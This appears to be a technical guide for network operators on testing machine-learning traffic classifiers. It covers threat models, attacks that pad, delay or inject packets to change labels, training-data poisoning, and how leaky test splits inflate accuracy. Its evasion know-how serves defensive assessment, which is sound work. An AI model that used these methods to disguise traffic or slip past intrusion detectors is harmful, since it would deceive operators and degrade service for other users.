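# Assessing the Robustness of Machine-Learning Traffic Classifiers in Operator Networks

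## Traffic classifiers and how altered traffic can mislead them

Traffic classification means sorting network traffic into categories, such as online gaming, file transfer or a suspected attack, so that the operator can treat them differently. Operators rarely control the devices that send the traffic, so they have to work out what it is from the packets passing through. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes five groups of uses: better service for applications that cannot tolerate delay, intrusion detection, capacity planning and billing, troubleshooting, and legal duties such as data retention. The consequences of a wrong label vary considerably between these uses. One mislabelled connection has little effect on a capacity forecast, but if a router acts on the label immediately, the traffic takes the wrong path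 or gets past a filter.

Operators once labelled traffic by its port number, a packet header field that was mostly unique to each well-known application. This stopped working when most applications moved to web protocols and shared cloud servers. Operators then turned to deep packet inspection, which searches packet contents for patterns typical of a protocol, but encryption has since made it much less effective. A machine-learning traffic classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to assign a label based on outward features of the traffic, such as packet sizes and timing.

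### Flows and what encryption leaves visible

A traffic classifier labels flows. A flow is the ordered series of packets exchanged between two endpoints in one connection. Network equipment usually recognises a flow's packets by the two addresses, two port numbers and transport protocol in their headers. A flow meter, which may be a router or a separate probe, groups the packets and keeps a record of each flow. It closes the record when the connection ends, when no packet has arrived for a while (typically 15 to 30 seconds on a busy network, according to Pekár and colleagues), or when the flow has run for a set maximum, typically 5 to 30 minutes. A two-hour gaming session can therefore reach the classifier as four or more records, and all but the first lack the opening packets.

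Encryption hides what packets carry. For some years, one very useful clue stayed visible because a client starting an encrypted web connection sent the server's name in plain text, in the Server Name Indication field. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides that too, but an observer on the path can still see each packet's length, direction and arrival time. The public dataset CESNET-QUIC22 contains this kind of data. According to *FlowCLIP* (2026), it holds about 153 million flows from an internet provider's backbone and records, for up to 30 packets of each flow, the size in bytes, the time in milliseconds since the previous packet, and the direction (+1 towards the server, -1 towards the client).

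Packet sizes and timings can help distinguish one application from another. Bulk downloads fill packets close to the maximum size, while a remote-desktop session sends small packets that follow the user's keystrokes. Streaming tends to produce evenly spaced packets, while human activity produces bursts. Sizes mostly stay the same as packets cross the network, but queueing changes their timings. *The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (2026), which studies the move to quantum-resistant encryption, found that packet length was the most informative single feature and that adding timing to length and direction never improved accuracy. Its experiments used one neural network architecture, so they do not show that delaying packets cannot change a label. A model that has learned to rely on timings will respond to changes in them, even if it could have classified the traffic just as accurately without them.

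### One flow, from packets to a path

Suppose an operator has two routes to the same destination, one fast but with little capacity and one slower with plenty. It sends flows with the label "gaming" over the fast route. Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, use a case of this kind to motivate their method for testing classifiers. The arrangement is sensible on its face, since a traditional online game needs only a few hundred kilobits per second, as Wang, Lyu and Sivaraman (2025), in *Games Are Not Equal*, note. (Cloud gaming, in which a remote server renders the game and streams it as video, needs tens of megabits and would fill such a route quickly.)

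In an invented flow of three packets, the client sends 100 bytes, the server answers 20 milliseconds later with 400 bytes, and the client sends 130 bytes 10 milliseconds after that. Feature extraction turns this sequence into the model's input, which might be three numbers: a mean packet length of 210 bytes, a mean gap between packets of 15 milliseconds and a longest gap of 20 milliseconds. The model uses these numbers to compute a score for each possible label. "Gaming" scores highest, so the router sends later packets of the flow over the fast route.

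If *p* is the packet sequence, φ is feature extraction and *f* is the model, the label is *f*(φ(*p*)). The model receives only φ(*p*), so anyone who wants a different label has to change the packets in a way that changes φ(*p*). This indirection causes most of the technical difficulty in testing.

### Summary features and packet sequences

Many traffic classifiers work like the one in the example but use many more numbers. *TDDM-Melatt* (2026) gives a typical list of 76 features. Of these, 16 concern packet length, 20 timing, 12 counts of packets and bytes, and 10 rates, and the remaining 18 include counts of control flags in the packet headers. A common model for such input is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label. Each tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether the mean length is below 250 bytes or the longest gap is above 30 milliseconds,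 and ends at a label. A small neural network, which passes the features through a few layers of weighted sums, can also assign the label.

The other design feeds a larger neural network the sequence of packet lengths, directions and gaps between packets instead of a summary. In a convolutional network, short filters slide along the sequence and respond to local patterns, such as a small request followed by a run of full-size replies. A transformer compares every packet with every other, so it can detect relations between distant parts of the flow.

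Neural models have not clearly replaced older classifiers that rely on packet statistics. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026), AppScanner, a 2016 random forest that uses eighteen statistics of packet size, came within 0.02 macro-F1 of a modern neural model on one of two datasets. Macro-F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight. An assessor should be prepared for either design.

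In practice, the type of classifier affects how well a standard search for weaknesses works. For images, the usual method uses derivatives to compute how much a tiny change to each pixel would increase the model's error, then nudges all the pixels in the harmful direction and repeats. Much the same method works on a sequence model, because packet lengths and gaps are its direct input. With summary features, the calculation cannot simply run from the label back to the packets. In a random forest, it fails within the model itself, because a tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to change the features.

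A small neural network does supply slopes for its features, but not for the packets, because φ, which computes the features from the packets, contains operations without a useful slope. The number of packets changes in whole steps, and the number of distinct packet lengths can jump when one packet grows by a byte. The tester also can't run φ in reverse, because different flows can have the same features. A flow with packets of 200, 210 and 220 bytes and gaps of 10 and 20 milliseconds gives the same three numbers as the gaming flow above. Some sets of features don't correspond to any possible flow. If the search moves the longest gap from 20 milliseconds to 12 and leaves the mean at 15, the average gap exceeds the longest one. The model will still assign a label to those numbers, but Jin and Apostolaki remark that working with such inputs is "like defending against an impossible attack".

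Even when a classifier's output can be differentiated all the way back to the packets, a gradient-based search may produce impossible traffic. With a sequence model, for example, the search may choose gaps between packets that no real congestion control, the mechanism by which a sender adjusts its rate, would produce.

### Passing other traffic off as gaming

Jin and Apostolaki consider two parties who might want to exploit the fast route, and the harm is different in each case.

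The first is an application developer, malicious or merely self-interested, whose product is not a game. She resizes some packets, or delays a few, until the classifier labels her traffic as gaming and sends it over the fast route. Since she wants the application to run better, she will accept only changes that reduce its performance by less than the fast route improves it. The direct harm is an unfair advantage over her competitors, whose users do not get the fast route, but the route will also become congested if enough developers do this.

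An attacker who controls a compromised router on the path aims to fill the low-capacity route that the operator uses for real-time traffic, not necessarily to benefit any individual flow. The router slightly alters other people's non-urgent traffic so that the classifier labels it as real-time and the operator's policy sends it over that route. The real games and calls there are then delayed or stop working.

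In both cases the altered flow is an adversarial input, meaning it was changed on purpose so that the classifier gives a wrong label. Jin and Apostolaki write the change as a function δ on packet sequences and require that *f*(φ(δ(*p*))) ≠ *f*(φ(*p*)) and that the flow still does its original job. Without the second requirement, the inequality would prove very little. For example, if the packets of an internet phone call are delayed long enough, a classifier may well label the call as web browsing, but by then nobody can hold a conversation over it, and it is doubtful whether the new label is a mistake.

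Any different label satisfies the inequality, but the developer needs a particular one. Usama, Qadir and colleagues (2019), in *The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum*, call her kind of attack targeted, and one where any wrong label will do non-targeted. If the classifier mistakes a file transfer for e-mail, the inequality is satisfied but she gains nothing. Counting all wrong labels can therefore overstate the danger to the fast route.

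Usama and colleagues also separate attacks by when they happen. Evasion alters the input at prediction time, as both attacks on the fast route do. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, for instance by getting file transfers labeled "gaming" into the data the operator uses to build its next model. An operator may also have to guard against poisoning by controlling where its training data and labels come from, but a test that alters flows after training will not reveal poisoning.

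The last distinction is between white-box testing, where the tester has full access to the model, and black-box testing, where the tester sees at most its outputs. An operator that built its own classifier can do white-box testing. Real attackers seldom have full access, so white-box results may exaggerate the risk. Jin and Apostolaki reply that secrecy is a poor defence and that operators should know their worst case. They add that black-box methods also find inputs that mislead the classifier, though less often. Their argument seems right, provided that nobody treats a white-box result as a forecast of what an outsider will achieve.

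### Why high clean accuracy is weak evidence of resistance

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test flows that the classifier labels correctly, and it is the figure developers normally report. A model with 95% clean accuracy may still be easy to mislead with altered traffic.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate on unaltered traffic but differ widely in how much alteration it takes to mislead them. Suppose a classifier labels a flow as a game if its mean packet length is below a threshold, and as a download otherwise. If every game in the test set has a mean below 300 bytes and every download has a mean of at least 1,000, any threshold between those values gives 100% accuracy. Suppose the sender of a download of 100 packets with a mean of 1,000 bytes then adds dummy packets of 100 bytes each. With a threshold of 900 bytes, 13 dummy packets are enough to get the download labelled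 as a game. With a threshold of 350, it takes 261. The test set does not reveal this difference because the two classifiers disagree only on flows with means between 350 and 900 bytes, which an attacker can create but the test set does not contain.

Real models use many features, so the boundary is harder to picture. Jin and Apostolaki attribute the models' weakness to altered traffic partly to their learning coincidences in the training data that happen to go with a label. Such coincidences can greatly inflate a model's score even on unaltered traffic. Sharma and colleagues trained a model on a dataset in which each recording contained a single application. Its macro-F1 was 0.992 when flows from the same recording could appear in both training and test data, but 0.567 when each recording was confined to one or the other. Much of the higher score apparently came from recognising the recording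 rather than the application.

A model can be both highly accurate and highly vulnerable. Jin and Apostolaki report attack success rates above 80% against three neural models that had done well in ordinary tests.

### What operators and vendors use now

The fast gaming route is an illustration, not a reported incident. In the best-documented live case, Wang and colleagues installed a classifier at an internet provider that hosts NVIDIA's cloud-gaming servers. It uses a random forest to identify the game from packet sizes and timings in the first five seconds of a session, and was over 95% accurate in the laboratory. The system ran for three months and covered hundreds of thousands of sessions. Its purpose was measurement. The provider needs to know which game is being played because a low frame rate is a problem in a shooting game but matters little in a card game. Wang and colleagues mention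 giving demanding games priority only as a possible next step for operators.

Providers can make money from that next step. Telefónica announced a trial of assured network quality for cloud gaming in 2023, and Singtel reserved part of its 5G network for Tencent games in 2025. A provider that sells better treatment for games has a use for a traffic classifier, although neither service strictly needs one because a game company can also request the capacity directly.

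Vendors' marketing describes broader use. AppLogic Networks' *Advanced Traffic Classification*, a 2025 white paper, presents supervised models that use 150 flow parameters to sort encrypted traffic by category and by individual application, as part of a product for traffic management and charging. According to ipoque's *Powering network analytics with machine learning & AI*, the company's software applies decision trees and convolutional and recurrent networks to more than 1,000 features, so one product can combine both designs. ipoque (2025) also claims that telecom operators already use the software to manage their networks. Enea sells a component that sorts fully encrypted flows by type of service, such as streaming video or audio calls. According to Jin and Apostolaki, some large companies build their own classifiers, including AT&T, Microsoft's Azure, and the suppliers Cisco and Juniper.

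AppLogic Networks goes further and claims that machine learning can expose disguised traffic because the behaviour of an authentic service is "extraordinarily difficult to emulate". That may be true, but the download with 13 dummy packets did not have to emulate a game, only cross the classifier's decision boundary. However, Jin and Apostolaki attacked research models trained on public datasets, not AppLogic's product, which also tracks the state of each protocol and links related flows. Changing the output of one model in such a product may not change the final label.

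## Deciding which attackers to test against

A claim that a traffic classifier is robust means little without a description of the attacker, because a classifier can withstand one attacker and fail against another. In the earlier example of the 100-packet download, an attacker who can add 20 dummy packets of 100 bytes lowers the mean length from 1,000 bytes to 850. This evades a classifier with a threshold of 900 bytes but not one with a threshold of 350. An attacker who can only delay packets evades neither, because delay does not change packet lengths.

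A threat model states the attacker's goal, position, knowledge and permitted changes to traffic. It determines which altered flows count as successful attacks, so an operator has to write it before generating any. Most of the information for it is in routing policies, network diagrams and supplier contracts rather than in the classifier.

### Goal and position

An attacker who wants the fast route needs its traffic labelled "gaming" or something else that the operator sends by that route. If games and video calls share the route, nobody gains by having a game labelled as a call, but someone sending a backup gains from either label. An operator should therefore list the action it takes for each label and count an attack as successful only if it changes the action in the attacker's favour.

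If an intrusion detector has only two labels, "attack" and "benign", any misclassified malicious flow is labelled "benign", which is what an attacker trying to evade detection wants. An attacker who can alter other people's traffic might instead try to get a competitor's service flagged as an attack. Operators that block flagged traffic automatically should test for this separately.

The attacker's position limits which packets they can alter, and how. An end-host attacker controls the client or the server and holds the encryption keys, so they can send longer or extra packets that the other side will accept. An in-path attacker controls a device such as a router. They can delay an encrypted packet, but the receiver will detect any change to its contents.

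To assess in-path attackers, the operator should find out where the classifier takes its measurements. A compromised router can affect the label only if packets cross it before they reach that point. Packets leaving a customer's home first cross the home gateway and the access network, while replies first cross the networks on the far side of the measurement point. The operator can list the devices on these paths, note who runs each one, and decide which compromises are plausible enough to test.

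An end-host attacker that controls both ends of a connection can change the traffic in both directions. Application developers usually have this control because they run the servers as well as the app. *NetGuise* (2026), a proposal for getting traffic past censors, also assumes it. A program on the client and a cooperating relay beyond the censor each shape the packets they send, so that the flow looks like one from a permitted application. An operator that expects such attackers should test changes in both directions.

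### Permitted changes

Jin and Apostolaki test against two attackers, each of whom can alter packets in only one direction. The end-host attacker may delay packets by a total of at most 20% of the flow's original duration, pad at most 20% of the packets with dummy bytes, and inject at most 20 extra packets. The in-path attacker may only delay packets, with the same limit on total delay.

Four numbers, (delay, padding, injection, splitting), record these limits. Delay is a percentage of the flow's duration, padding is a percentage of its packets, and injection is a number of packets. Splitting is the percentage of packets that the attacker may cut in two, each at most once. The end-host attacker is (20, 20, 20, 0), and the in-path attacker would be (20, 0, 0, 0). Jin and Apostolaki use this notation, with "w" or "b" in front for white-box or black-box access, to describe 16 attackers of different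 strengths. The notation leaves out the direction and the number of bytes that a padded packet may gain, so a test record should state those too.

The same limits can be strict for one flow and generous for another. The three-packet gaming flow described earlier lasts 30 milliseconds, so the attacker may add 6 milliseconds of delay in total. They can't pad anything, since 20% of three packets is less than one packet, but the 20 packets they may inject would outnumber the originals almost seven to one. In a flow of 10,000 packets, they may pad 2,000, and 20 injected packets would barely change the flow as a whole. But if the classifier reads only the first 30 packets, the injected ones could make up two-thirds of its input.

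The delay limit has a similar problem with long flows. In a five-minute flow, 20% is a minute, and the percentage limit alone lets the attacker add it all to one packet. A file transfer might still work with that delay, but a phone call would be unusable. For interactive traffic, the operator should also limit the delay of each packet, which Jin and Apostolaki's method allows.

They describe their two attackers as realistic and rational, but the 20% figures are modelling choices. An operator can set its own limits by working out what each attacker stands to gain or lose. If the fast route saves 40 milliseconds per packet, a developer who has to delay every packet by 40 milliseconds to get it gains nothing. But if the operator labels each flow once and keeps the label, the developer may accept a much longer delay at the start. The random forest that Wang and colleagues installed identifies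 the game from the first five seconds of a session, and an application could tolerate five bad seconds in exchange for an hour on a better route. The operator should therefore find out when its classifier assigns a label and whether anything checks that label later.

An attacker who controls a router delays other people's traffic, so their main constraint is that customers may complain or the operator's monitoring may raise an alarm. The thresholds for those alarms are a reasonable starting point for the limit on in-path delay.

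### Knowledge and feedback

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) examines how much "power" an attacker could actually obtain over five things: the training data, the features, the model, the detector's output and the traffic itself. The attacker has taken over a computer inside the monitored network and wants to remain undetected.

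They find partial knowledge of the features realistic. All such detectors work from network traffic, so an expert can guess that packet sizes or connection times matter, but learning the full feature list is hard. The operator should check what its own publications and its vendor's documents disclose.

Apruzzese and colleagues consider access to the model much less likely, because it runs on well-protected machines that few other machines can reach. An attacker who had taken over the detector would also have more direct ways to get what they want than subtly altering traffic. The operator still needs to know who can copy the model file, including contractors and the vendor's staff.

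An attacker who doesn't have the model could still learn about it through queries, by sending flows and observing how the classifier labels them. Apruzzese and colleagues see two obstacles. Each query puts more suspicious traffic on a network that has other defences, and the resulting alerts go to administrators, not to the attacker. They name three exceptions: the detector's output may trigger automatic blocking that the attacker can observe, the attacker may gain access to the logs, or they may buy the same commercial product and experiment on it privately.

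A developer who wants the fast route is in a better position because her unusual flows don't have to look malicious, and she can measure whether they arrive sooner. These measurements will be noisy and will reveal only the route, not the model's scores, but she can still use them as feedback. An operator should ask whether a customer could tell from outside how the network treated a flow, and how many flows one customer could try before anyone noticed.

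In other industries, the number of queries outsiders can make to a model varies widely. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI. The conditions for white-box evasion by an outsider were present in 4.1% of cases, and in 34.6% if the attacker did not need the model. About 37% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100 and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the black-box attacks in their comparison needed. The survey wasn't about network traffic, so an operator can't adopt its percentages, but it suggests that testers should not choose a query limit just because published attacks use it.

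The last part of the attacker's knowledge is whether they can see later packets before altering earlier ones. Jin and Apostolaki's tool, PANTS, starts from the complete original flow, so its change to the first packet can depend on the last. An attacker controlling a router has to forward the first packet before the last one exists, and doesn't know the flow's total duration, on which the 20% limit depends. An end-host attacker, such as an application's developer, knows more. She can plan what her application will send and use recorded sessions to predict typical replies, though not their exact timing. Tests that use the whole flow may therefore overstate what either attacker could do live, especially the one at the router.

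### Influence on the training data

Operators that retrain on captured traffic also have to consider poisoning. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can insert traffic but cannot remove existing traffic or change labels. The inserted traffic contains a pattern that the model learns to associate with the benign label. The attacker later adds the same pattern to malicious traffic.

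In tests on traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the attack succeeded up to 70% of the time when the attacker's samples made up 0.1% of the training data, and 95% of the time at 1%. Performance on clean traffic barely changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem. But when a neural network derived the features automatically, the attack succeeded less than 7% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned. The attacker also needed a small labelled sample of similar traffic.

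Apruzzese and colleagues consider this indirect poisoning infeasible unless the attacker can read the training data, because otherwise they cannot know whether their samples were included. That is reasonable for an organisation that selects its training data carefully, but less so for an internet provider that retrains on its customers' flows, since any customer can contribute some. Such a provider should work out what share of the training data one customer could supply and how it assigns the labels. If it takes labels from the server name in the opening packets, the sender can also influence the label, a power that Severi and colleagues do not give their attacker.

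### A threat model for the gaming route

The table below applies these questions to the two attackers who want to exploit the fast gaming route. The permitted changes come from Jin and Apostolaki, with one addition for a developer who controls both ends of the connection. The other entries are assumptions about an imaginary operator, and a real operator would replace them with its own answers.

| Field | What the operator should ask | Application developer (end host) | Compromised router (in path) |
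|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which labels lead to the fast route? | One of those labels for her own flows | One of those labels for as much non-urgent traffic as possible |
| Position | Who controls the endpoints and the devices before the classifier? | Client, and probably server | One device that packets cross before the classifier |
| Knowledge of features | What have we or our vendor disclosed? | Partial, by informed guessing | Partial, by informed guessing |
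| Knowledge of model | Who can copy the model file? | None | None, unless the intruder has also reached the classifier |
| Queries | Can an outsider tell which route a flow took? | Yes, by measuring delay, with some noise | Only if the intruder can also observe the routes |
| Influence on training data | Do we retrain on captured traffic, and who labels it? | Can contribute flows if we do | Can change the timing of captured flows if we do |
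| Permitted changes | When does the attack stop paying, or become noticeable? | (20, 20, 20, 0) in one direction, then in both | (20, 0, 0, 0) in one direction |
| Sight of later packets | Does the classifier decide before the flow ends? | Can plan her own packets and predict replies | None |

Neither attacker in the table has the model, but PANTS requires full access to it. Researchers disagree about whether a test that gives the attacker so much knowledge is useful.

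### The dispute over realism

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed attacks on intrusion detectors published up to March 2021 and concluded that few assumed realistic conditions. Many changed the feature values directly, which a real attacker could do only by taking over the component that computes them. In their most realistic case, the attacker alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data. *PLAA* (2026), which proposes a way to evade intrusion detectors, also calls white-box access unrealistic and assumes that the attacker knows neither the features nor the model.

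elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, go further. They base their argument on an attack tree, a diagram that starts from the attacker's aim and branches into the things the attacker would need. At some points the attacker can choose between branches, and at others they need everything below. To evade an intrusion detector by altering packets, for example, they have to keep both the connection and the malicious activity working. They also have to know which features the model reads, and to find packet changes that move those features in the right direction without harmful side effects on others. elShehaby and Matrawy mark many of these prerequisites as doubtful.

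The three attack routes that elShehaby and Matrawy find somewhat practical each have a drawback. An attacker can make random changes without knowing anything about the model, but these may make the malicious traffic easier to detect. Inferring the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times is slow and depends on network conditions. Training a surrogate model requires suitable data, and the study that elShehaby and Matrawy discuss gave the attacker half of the target's training dataset. If the operator retrains regularly, the attacker's knowledge may also go out of date. Even so, elShehaby and Matrawy say explicitly that they do not claim such attacks are harmless.

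*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) also argues that hardening a model may not be worthwhile, because it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. If *A* is the accuracy of the ordinary model and *p* is the share of inputs that are adversarial, hardening breaks even when it lowers accuracy by *A* × *p*. With 95% accuracy and 1% adversarial inputs, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile.

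This calculation ignores training costs and assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that all mistakes are equally harmful. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning makes hardening worthwhile as long as accuracy stays above about 86%. Raff and colleagues accept that the harms may differ by orders of magnitude. Their argument concerns when to harden a model, not whether to test it. An operator has to run tests to replace the assumption that every attack succeeds with a realistic figure.

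These criticisms only partly undermine Jin and Apostolaki's case for preparing for the worst instead of relying on secrecy. One doesn't affect PANTS, which produces packet sequences and not just feature values. Several others don't apply to the gaming route. The developer only needs her application to perform well and has no malicious activity to keep working. If she runs the server, she can reach the features of reply packets, which elShehaby and Matrawy count as out of an attacker's reach. She also gets feedback from the network. The remaining objection, that she almost certainly doesn't have the model, seems right.

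Secrecy may protect a model better than Jin and Apostolaki suggest. Operators rely on secret passwords all the time, and can change them after a leak. A model is harder to protect this way because retraining takes work, several people may have copies, and an adversarial input made for one model can also mislead another. But keeping the model secret still makes an attack harder. PANTS also measures the worst case only for what the attacker knows. An attacker who can alter traffic in both directions, or add more than 20 packets, could do more damage.

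Jin and Apostolaki's results give some idea of how much the extra knowledge helps. Across three classification tasks, four kinds of model and both attackers, PANTS succeeded on a median of 35% of all original flows, compared with 20% for Amoeba, a black-box method. PANTS had a larger relative advantage for the in-path attacker, who has fewer changes to choose from. Amoeba learns by trial and error from repeated feedback, so an operator can't infer from its 20% success rate what an attacker with only a few queries could achieve.

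Evidence about real attackers is mostly indirect. elShehaby and Matrawy cite a position paper by researchers from universities and industry who could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients, the derivatives on which most published attacks rely, and who concluded that real attackers use simpler methods. This is a reason to test simple methods too, but it is weak evidence of how often developers disguise their traffic, which might go unnoticed. Grosse and colleagues mention earlier reports of evasion in practice, though these concern AI systems in general. *NetGuise* shows that people may have a strong motive to make one application look like another, but it is a research design, not evidence that such disguises are in use.

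The motive for disguising traffic may also have nothing to do with the operator. A classifier may mislabel traffic that someone tunnels to get past a censor, or packets that software pads for privacy. Operators should therefore not assume that every unusual flow is an attack.

### Testing three levels of knowledge

An operator can test before settling this dispute by keeping the attacker's goal and permitted changes the same and running the test at three levels of attacker knowledge.

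A blind attacker gets no feedback from the classifier. The simplest one makes random changes within the limits, and a more capable one trains a surrogate on traffic it has collected, as *NetGuise* proposes. If the more capable attacker also has partial knowledge of the features, it is close to the attacker Apruzzese and colleagues consider most realistic.

A query-limited attacker can also send a fixed number of flows and learn how the operator treated each one. The operator should set that number based on its own network. For the gaming route, 100 trial flows seems a modest limit, since a developer could probably send that many in an afternoon.

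A fully informed attacker has the model and the feature extraction code, and can see the whole flow in advance. PANTS assumes this kind of attacker.

Comparing the three results is more useful than looking at any one of them. Suppose a fully informed attacker succeeds on 60% of flows against each of two classifiers. A blind attacker succeeds on 5% of flows against the first classifier and 45% against the second, while an attacker with 100 queries succeeds on 10% and 50%. A white-box test alone would make the two look equally weak, but fixing the second is much more urgent because an attacker needs to know almost nothing to mislead it. The first classifier's robustness depends heavily on secrecy, so its operator should restrict access to the model file, make it harder to tell from outside which route a flow took, and be ready to retrain if the file leaks.

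A fully informed attacker can do anything a less informed one can if both have the same goal and permitted changes, so the fully informed attacker's true success rate can't be lower. The measured rate can still be lower, because the search may miss attacks that exist. If a blind test succeeds more often than the white-box test, the tester should improve the white-box search before drawing any conclusion from the white-box result.

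Two attackers at three levels of knowledge make six tests, and testing changes in both directions adds more. An operator with little time could start with the blind and fully informed (white-box) versions of the end-host attacker. If their success rates are close and the white-box search is good, a query-limited test is unlikely to add much.

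## Choosing test traffic and measuring ordinary accuracy

A robustness test alters recorded flows, so its result applies only to traffic like those recordings. An attack success rate measured on flows from an operator's own office poorly predicts the rate for customers on a congested mobile network. The recordings also affect which alterations can fool the classifier. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) reports that the information useful for classifying weakly encrypted malware traffic lay mainly in the packets' bytes, while for strongly encrypted website traffic it lay mainly in the packet sequence. Delay and padding may barely affect a classifier trained on the malware traffic, but that result would not apply to one trained on the website traffic.

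### Sampling the operator's own traffic

The test set should resemble the traffic the classifier will label next. Packet timing depends on congestion, so the operator should record traffic at busy and quiet hours and on each kind of access network, such as fibre, cable and mobile. It should also note application versions, since an update can change packet sizes and timings.

In *ShortcutCatcher*, Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested a random forest on newer traffic. On 27 Android applications, its macro-F1 was 0.76 on flows from the training period and 0.56 on flows recorded a month later. On another set of 25 applications, it fell from 0.77 to 0.60 when the test flows came from a different version of each application. The model used all the packet header fields, including addresses, so changes in the applications' behaviour may account for only part of each drop.

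In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) advise operators and researchers to keep the class proportions of the collected traffic in the test set, even if they balance the training set. If the test set is too large, the paper recommends stratified sampling, which shrinks every class by the same proportion.

A random sample may contain very few flows of a rare class. If games are 1% of flows, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 of them, and the confidence interval for games will be wide. The operator can record extra flows of rare classes, as long as it then weights the results by each class's share of real traffic. For example, if an attack succeeds on 50% of backups and 10% of web flows, a test set with equal numbers of each gives an overall success rate of 30%. If real traffic is 30% backups and 70% web flows, the correct rate is 22%.

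### Labels and privacy

The operator needs a correct label for each test flow. The labels can't come from the classifier under test, and they shouldn't come from another product that may make the same mistakes, because the test would then measure agreement between the two rather than accuracy. The most reliable labels come from test devices on which staff run one known application at a time, or from volunteers whose devices log which application opened each connection.

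Even then, a device running one application also sends other traffic, such as software updates. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao and colleagues found that 5% of the packets in one popular dataset and 10% in another belonged to protocols irrelevant to the task. They also follow earlier research in labeling every flow recorded during a website visit with that website, but concede that this is questionable. An operator should check a sample of its labels by hand.

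Server names are an easier source of labels for customer traffic, but the classifier's input must not include them. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, estimate that a model given more than the first 700 bytes of a connection will generally receive the server name. Hiding the name reduced one model's accuracy from 0.44 to 0.38 and barely changed another's, partly because the name's position varies between browsers. The leak had a small effect in their experiments, but it is easy to prevent.

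Recordings of customer traffic are sensitive even without readable contents, because traffic classifiers are built to infer what people are doing from packet sizes and timings. An operator should settle the legal basis before it records anything, and use test devices and consenting volunteers where it can. For other traffic, it can discard packet contents during capture, replace customer addresses with random codes, restrict access and set a deletion date. Each customer should keep the same code throughout the dataset so that the operator can tell which flows belong to the same customer when it divides them into training and test data.

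### How a random split gives away the answer

Developers commonly put a random 80% of their data into the training set and the rest into the test set. This works if the examples are independent, but traffic records often aren't. The two-hour gaming session mentioned earlier reaches the classifier as at least four flow records. If one of the four lands in the test set, the chance that the other three do too is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The model has therefore almost certainly trained on part of the same session, with the same player, server and home connection.

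The leak is worse when researchers split individual packets at random. TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, numbers the bytes in each direction from a random starting point, so packets in the same flow have numbers close to each other and usually far from those of other flows. A model can learn to associate a flow's range of numbers with a website, and then recognise the flow's remaining packets in the test set. This doesn't help it recognise the next visit to the website, when the numbers will be different.

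In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao and colleagues retested five large neural models. Earlier publications had reported accuracies of up to 98% for this type of model. The retest kept all packets of a flow on the same side of the train-test split, and the task was to identify which of 120 websites a packet came from. Even after full retraining for the task, the models classified only 28% to 44% of packets correctly, and a much simpler model did better than all five.

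Keeping flows whole removes the clue from packet numbering, but other clues remain. Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran 348 experiments in which they hid or randomised parts of the packets, then trained and tested two neural models, ET-BERT and YaTC, on what was left. Each model chose among ten classes. When they randomised addresses and port numbers, ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.51 and YaTC's from 0.90 to 0.62, averaged over twelve ways of preparing the data. In one setup that used the first bytes of each flow, ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.10, no better than guessing.

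These two models read raw bytes, and the study by Wickramasinghe and colleagues excluded classifiers that use packet sizes and timings. Those classifiers never receive addresses, so they can't memorise them, but they can still learn the delay or packet sizes typical of the recording location. The only reliable protection is to put each whole recording in either the training set or the test set, as Sharma and colleagues did in the comparison described earlier.

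Also splitting the data by time better matches real use, where a model trained on past traffic labels future traffic. In *ShortcutCatcher*, Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest to sort flows from encrypted virtual private network (VPN) tunnels into six services, such as chat and streaming. Macro-F1 was 0.88 with a random split and 0.11 on later flows. The model had relied on clock values in the packet headers, which happened to match the order in which the dataset's creators had recorded the services. The dataset was small, with 240 flows in the final test, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

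They then removed misleading features automatically. Their procedure finds the five features the model relies on most, retrains the model without each in turn, and permanently drops the one whose removal most improves results on a separate verification set. It repeats this until no features are left, then keeps the best model. On the later VPN flows, macro-F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.44. Because the verification set influences the choice of features, the final figure has to come from a third set the procedure has never used. An operator that adjusts its classifier after seeing test results should keep a third set for the same reason.

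The buyer of a commercial classifier may not know what is in its training data, so the safest choice of test traffic is traffic recorded after the vendor finished training the model.

### What shortcuts do to a robustness figure

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with a label only because of how someone collected the data. Shortcuts inflate clean accuracy, but they can raise or lower an attack's success rate. A classifier that recognises games by server address will keep its label however much an attacker delays or pads the packets, so it will look robust in a test limited to those changes, even though a developer could defeat it by renting a server in the right address range. A classifier that has learned the typical delay of one laboratory may instead change its label after a small delay that a better model would ignore.

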